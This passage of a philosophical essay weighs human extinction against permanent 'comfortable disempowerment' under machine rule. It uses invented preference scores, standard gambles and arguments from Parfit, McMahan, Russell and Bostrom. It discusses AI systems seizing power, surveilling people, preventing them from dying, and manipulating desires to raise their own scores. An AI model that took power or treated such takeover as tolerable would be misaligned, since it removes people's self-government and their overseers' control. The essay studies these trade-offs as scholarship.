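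She could have both, but the aversion would still need a strength of more than 69 to change the ranking, because a wish that both outcomes frustrate completely adds the same amount to each.

The rows for her children and for humanity may also double count some losses. If her children fall short of thriving only because they have no say in how their society is run, the row for self-government already includes their 6-point loss. The same might be true of the 2 points for humanity. Removing both would reduce the loss from disempowerment to 23.

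### If only some people have the aversion

Suppose a share *q* of people have an aversion of strength *a* and everyone's other wishes match the mother's. The average loss from comfortable disempowerment is then 31 + *qa*, which exceeds 100 when *qa* exceeds 69. If *q* is 21%, like the share of Britons who chose nuclear war over communism, the aversion has to be stronger than about 329. If *q* is 79%, the Ukrainian figure for rejecting a Russian-controlled government, it has to be stronger than about 87.

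Neither figure measures an aversion to machine rule. The Ukrainian one is probably much too high for this purpose, because the experiment's participants did not have to choose between foreign rule and human extinction. An aversion of 329 would be more than five times as strong as the mother's wishes for her own life and her children's lives combined, and it is hard to imagine what behavior would show that someone had it.

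To average the scores, we also have to assume that 69 points for one person are worth the same as 69 points for another. We can tell from a man's choices that he minds being ruled by AI more than losing his house, but not whether he minds it more than his neighbour does. If he gives it a higher score than his neighbour, he may feel everything more strongly, or he may just describe everything in stronger terms.

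One way to deal with this is to give everyone the same total of 100 points, so that nobody counts for more by wanting everything more. A strong aversion then takes points from the person's other wishes. Even if an enormous aversion takes up nearly all of someone's points, disempowerment can be at most 100 points worse for them than extinction. For each person without the aversion, extinction is 69 points worse. Disempowerment can therefore be worse overall only if 100*q* is greater than 69(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* is above about 41%.

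If each person's wishes are scaled to the same total, an aversion held by 21% of people can't reverse the ranking, however strong it is. If 79% hold it, the threshold rises from about 87 to about 107 on the original scale. Equal totals are not obviously right either, because they give someone who hardly cares about anything the same weight as someone who cares intensely. But if a small minority can reverse the ranking on one reasonable scale and not on another, it would be rash to rely on their aversion to show that disempowerment is worse.

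### Sums and overall choices

Parfit preferred Global theories, which ask what a person wants for their life, or some part of it, as a whole, to Summative theories, which add up the person's satisfied and frustrated desires. In his example, someone offers to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful.

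On a Summative theory, the addiction benefits you, because every day you have a very strong desire and satisfy it. These satisfactions outweigh your weaker wish not to be an addict. Parfit found this implausible, and most people would presumably turn the offer down.

Machine rulers could raise their score in the same way, by giving people cravings and then satisfying them. Those cravings are excluded if we count only the wishes people have now. But the many small wishes missing from the mother's list would still count, such as her wishes for a decent cup of coffee and a trip to Lisbon. Comfortable disempowerment would satisfy most of these and extinction would satisfy none, so a long enough list could outweigh almost any aversion. On a Global theory, she has already considered the coffee in deciding which future she prefers, so it doesn't count again.

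Parfit also compared fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. The endless life would contain a greater sum of satisfied desires, but he thought he would prefer the fifty years. Someone might likewise prefer a short life among free people to a very long one under supervision. Adding up satisfied desires could miss that preference, although extinction next year wouldn't give anyone fifty superb years.

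An all-things-considered preference may therefore be better evidence of what is good for a person than a sum of their wishes. But few people have compared these two futures, so many would have to decide on the spot. Their answer might also express a moral opinion. A man who says he would rather humanity died out than submit may be telling us what he thinks is honourable, and may be no better off if he gets his way.

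A majority vote is the simplest way to combine people's overall preferences. It avoids comparing the strength of one person's wishes with another's, but it ignores how much people care. The table shows two invented populations in which each person votes for the outcome that frustrates their wishes less.

| Share with the aversion | Strength of the aversion | Average loss from comfortable disempowerment | Average loss from extinction | Worse by the sum | Worse by majority vote |
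|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 400 | 115 | 100 | Disempowerment | Extinction |
| 79% | 75 | 90 | 100 | Extinction | Disempowerment |

In the second population, 79% of people lose 106 from disempowerment and 100 from extinction, so they slightly prefer extinction. The rest lose 31 from disempowerment and 100 from extinction. Most people would therefore vote for everyone to die to avoid a small additional loss, which seems a good reason not to settle the question by majority.

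### What risk of extinction would she accept?

Health economists sometimes measure how bad a condition is with a standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept to avoid it. The mother could choose between comfortable disempowerment for certain and a gamble in which everyone dies with probability *p* and otherwise all five of her wishes come true. If she minimises her expected loss, she is indifferent when 100*p* = 31, which is a 31% risk of extinction.

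This answer is alarming because it means she would accept almost a one in three chance that her children die to avoid a world where they are safe and comfortable but politically powerless. Most parents would probably refuse at a much lower risk. If she would refuse anything above 2%, and she judges gambles by expected loss, then comfortable disempowerment is a loss of about 2 points for her, not 31. The gamble is a useful way to check weights that seemed harmless when she wrote them down.

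She might also refuse because she dislikes gambling with death. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. But people are also reluctant to give up life when no gamble is involved. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

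The risk she should accept also depends on how good a future under human control would be for her. If that future would still frustrate half of her wish for self-government, as the present arguably does, its frustration score is 10. She is then indifferent when 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 31, so the acceptable risk is about 23%.

Someone who thinks disempowerment is worse than extinction would prefer even certain extinction to certain disempowerment, so the question for her is how likely disempowerment must be before she should choose certain extinction. A woman with the mother's wishes and an aversion of 100 loses 131 from disempowerment and 100 from extinction. If the alternative to certain extinction is a gamble between disempowerment and a future with no loss, she should choose extinction when the chance of disempowerment is above 100/131, or about 76%.

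A patient who answers a standard gamble usually risks only her own life. If the mother died but the world stayed free, she would lose 30 points for her life, 10 for her unfinished book and perhaps 6 for what her death did to her children, or 46 in all. To avoid disempowerment, she should then accept a 31/46, or about 67%, risk of her own death, which is more than twice the risk of extinction she would accept. McMahan drew this distinction in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), when he objected to the argument that since each of us should be willing to risk death for our country, we should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction. He replied that people may be willing to risk their own lives only if failure won't mean the death of everyone.

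Someone with a protected value may refuse to answer, or may give an answer that no finite weight can explain. One could instead rank the outcomes by protected values first and use the sum only to break ties. Suppose the mother will never trade away either her children's lives or the existence of self-governing people. Extinction violates both values and disempowerment violates only the second, so extinction is worse. If her second protected value is instead avoiding machine rule, each outcome violates one value, and she has no ranking until she decides which matters more.

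### Choosing between two sets of risks

Governments mostly choose between risks of extinction and disempowerment rather than certainties, and a policy that lowers one risk often raises the other. Suppose one AI policy carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of comfortable disempowerment, while another carries risks of 4% and 15%. With the mother's numbers, the first has an expected loss of about 11.6 and the second about 8.7. The second policy removes 6 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 10 of disempowerment risk, so it is better for her as long as disempowerment is less than 60% as bad as extinction.

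The philosopher Gregory Kavka would have compared the policies differently. As McMahan explains, Kavka held that when people can rank disasters and their probabilities but can't put reliable numbers on them, they should minimise the chance that any disaster happens. That would favour the first policy, whose risks add up to 15%, over the second, whose risks add up to 19%. McMahan preferred to reduce the chance of the worse disaster, as long as this doesn't raise the chance of the lesser one by significantly more. The second policy might fail even McMahan's test, since it raises the chance of the lesser disaster by 10 points and lowers the chance of the worse one by only 6.

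A ranking alone is of limited use because a government also needs to know roughly how much worse extinction is, but the ratio of 100 to 31 comes from invented numbers.

### Who may choose death for everyone?

McMahan doubted that Soviet rule would be worse than nuclear destruction, even if many people in the West would rather die than live under the Soviets. People who preferred death could still choose it under Soviet rule, but a nuclear war would kill those who preferred to live. He added that people who favour destruction for the sake of liberty pay less attention to liberty than their opponents do, because they ignore what everyone else would choose.

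Suppose the mother has an aversion of 80 to living under machine rule herself. Comfortable disempowerment would then frustrate her wishes by 111 points, which is more than extinction would. But if she could choose to die, she would lose 30 points for her life, 10 for her book, 20 for self-government, 2 for humanity and perhaps 12 for her children, who would lose their mother as well as their political freedom, for a total of 74. If she is free to die, an aversion that concerns only her own life can't make disempowerment worse for her than extinction, because extinction includes her death and frustrates her other wishes completely.

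But a machine government might not let people die. The Soviet Union couldn't have watched everyone all the time, but capable machines might be able to, and a system built to keep people safe would have a reason to. McMahan's argument would then fail for the people it was meant to help. Comfortable disempowerment could be terrible for someone who hated every day of it and had no way out, and it is unclear whether that life would still count as comfortable.

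Dying also harms other people. The mother can't escape machine rule this way without leaving two young children behind, so the option is worth least to people whose families most need them. Extinction would be far worse for the children, as McMahan could reply, but the option still gives her little freedom if she can't use it without harming them.

The argument is weakest for someone who is averse to anyone living under machine rule. If the mother's aversion of 80 is of this kind, her death would not satisfy it, because everyone else would still live under machine rule. Only the end of humanity or of machine rule would satisfy such an aversion. She would therefore lose 154 by dying, compared with 111 by living.

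If her neighbours would rather live under machines than die, her aversion on their behalf conflicts with what they want for themselves. It is an external preference, and Dworkin's worry about counting such preferences seems especially serious when satisfying one would mean killing the people it concerns. Her aversion should still count when we add up her own frustrated wishes, but it seems a weak reason for others to treat her neighbours as she would want.

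Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, objected to nuclear war on similar grounds. He wrote that whatever right a country has to defend its form of government, it has no right to exterminate millions of people in countries that want to stay out of the quarrel. He asked how Westerners' dislike of communism could entitle them to kill people in India and Africa. *The Quick and the Dead*, a 1950s editorial in Worldview, places Russell among the Europeans who argued for "life" at all costs, even if that meant Western surrender.

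Russell also discussed Patrick Henry, who demanded liberty or death during the American struggle for independence. Russell thought the slogan made sense for Henry, whose death might have helped other Americans become free. It makes no sense as a defence of human extinction, which would leave nobody to be free.

Part of Russell's case doesn't apply to permanent disempowerment. He argued that tyrannies eventually reform or fall, so improvement is possible as long as people exist. McMahan likewise assumed that Soviet rule would eventually end. If machine rule can never end, neither of them can appeal to later liberation. But their point about consent doesn't depend on liberation. Even if 79% of the world voted for extinction, about 1.7 billion people would not have agreed to die, including many children too young to understand the vote.

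Nobody has consented to disempowerment either, but it would leave those who object with much of what else they want, while extinction would leave them with nothing. This concerns who may impose which outcome, and it doesn't reduce anyone's frustration. A person with an aversion of 400 to human subjection would still lose more from machine rule than from extinction, even if they had no right to choose extinction for everyone else.

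### Counting years of life instead

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 analysis compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it kills everyone with probability *x*, building it increases life expectancy as long as 1,400(1 − *x*) is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

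The threshold depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If success added only 20 years, it would be about 33%. The threshold depends much less on whether people value later years less than earlier ones. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. In the simplest model, this lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

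Bostrom suggests that people could tolerate a higher risk of building a misaligned system, one that doesn't share their aims, than of extinction, because such a system might not kill everyone. On the model's assumptions, the tolerable risk of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%. If only years of life matter, a system that seizes power and keeps everyone healthy for 1,400 years is as good as one that people control. One could give years without power a lower quality rating, but the model has no separate term for self-government.

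The mother's wishes lead to a very different answer. Suppose that without superintelligence she will die at about 80, which frustrates half of her wish to go on living, a loss of 15 points, but her other wishes will come true. Suppose too that a successful launch would satisfy all five. She should then accept a risk of extinction of up to 15%. The 1,400 years make less difference to her because they can at most satisfy a wish with a weight of 30. If she would badly want to see the year 3000, that weight is too low.

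Now suppose half of all launches lead to comfortable disempowerment and none lead to extinction. Her expected loss from a launch is 15.5, so she should refuse, though by a narrow margin. A count of life-years would clearly favour launching.

Bostrom considers some wishes about other people. A grandmother might want superintelligence later than would be best for her because her grandchildren have time to wait, while a young man might want it sooner because his parents don't. Bostrom thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out. In a footnote, he acknowledges that people may also have preferences about future generations, but his models leave out those preferences, the wish to finish a book that people will read, and any aversion to living under machine rule.

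Bostrom stresses in his online introduction to the paper that it omits important factors and doesn't settle which timeline would be best all things considered. Häggström, a critic who reads it as mostly favouring speed, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and in Bostrom's models older people generally have more to gain from an early launch. But he doubts that AI will let him reach 65, so he may want much the same things that Bostrom counts in his model and just expect a launch to go worse.
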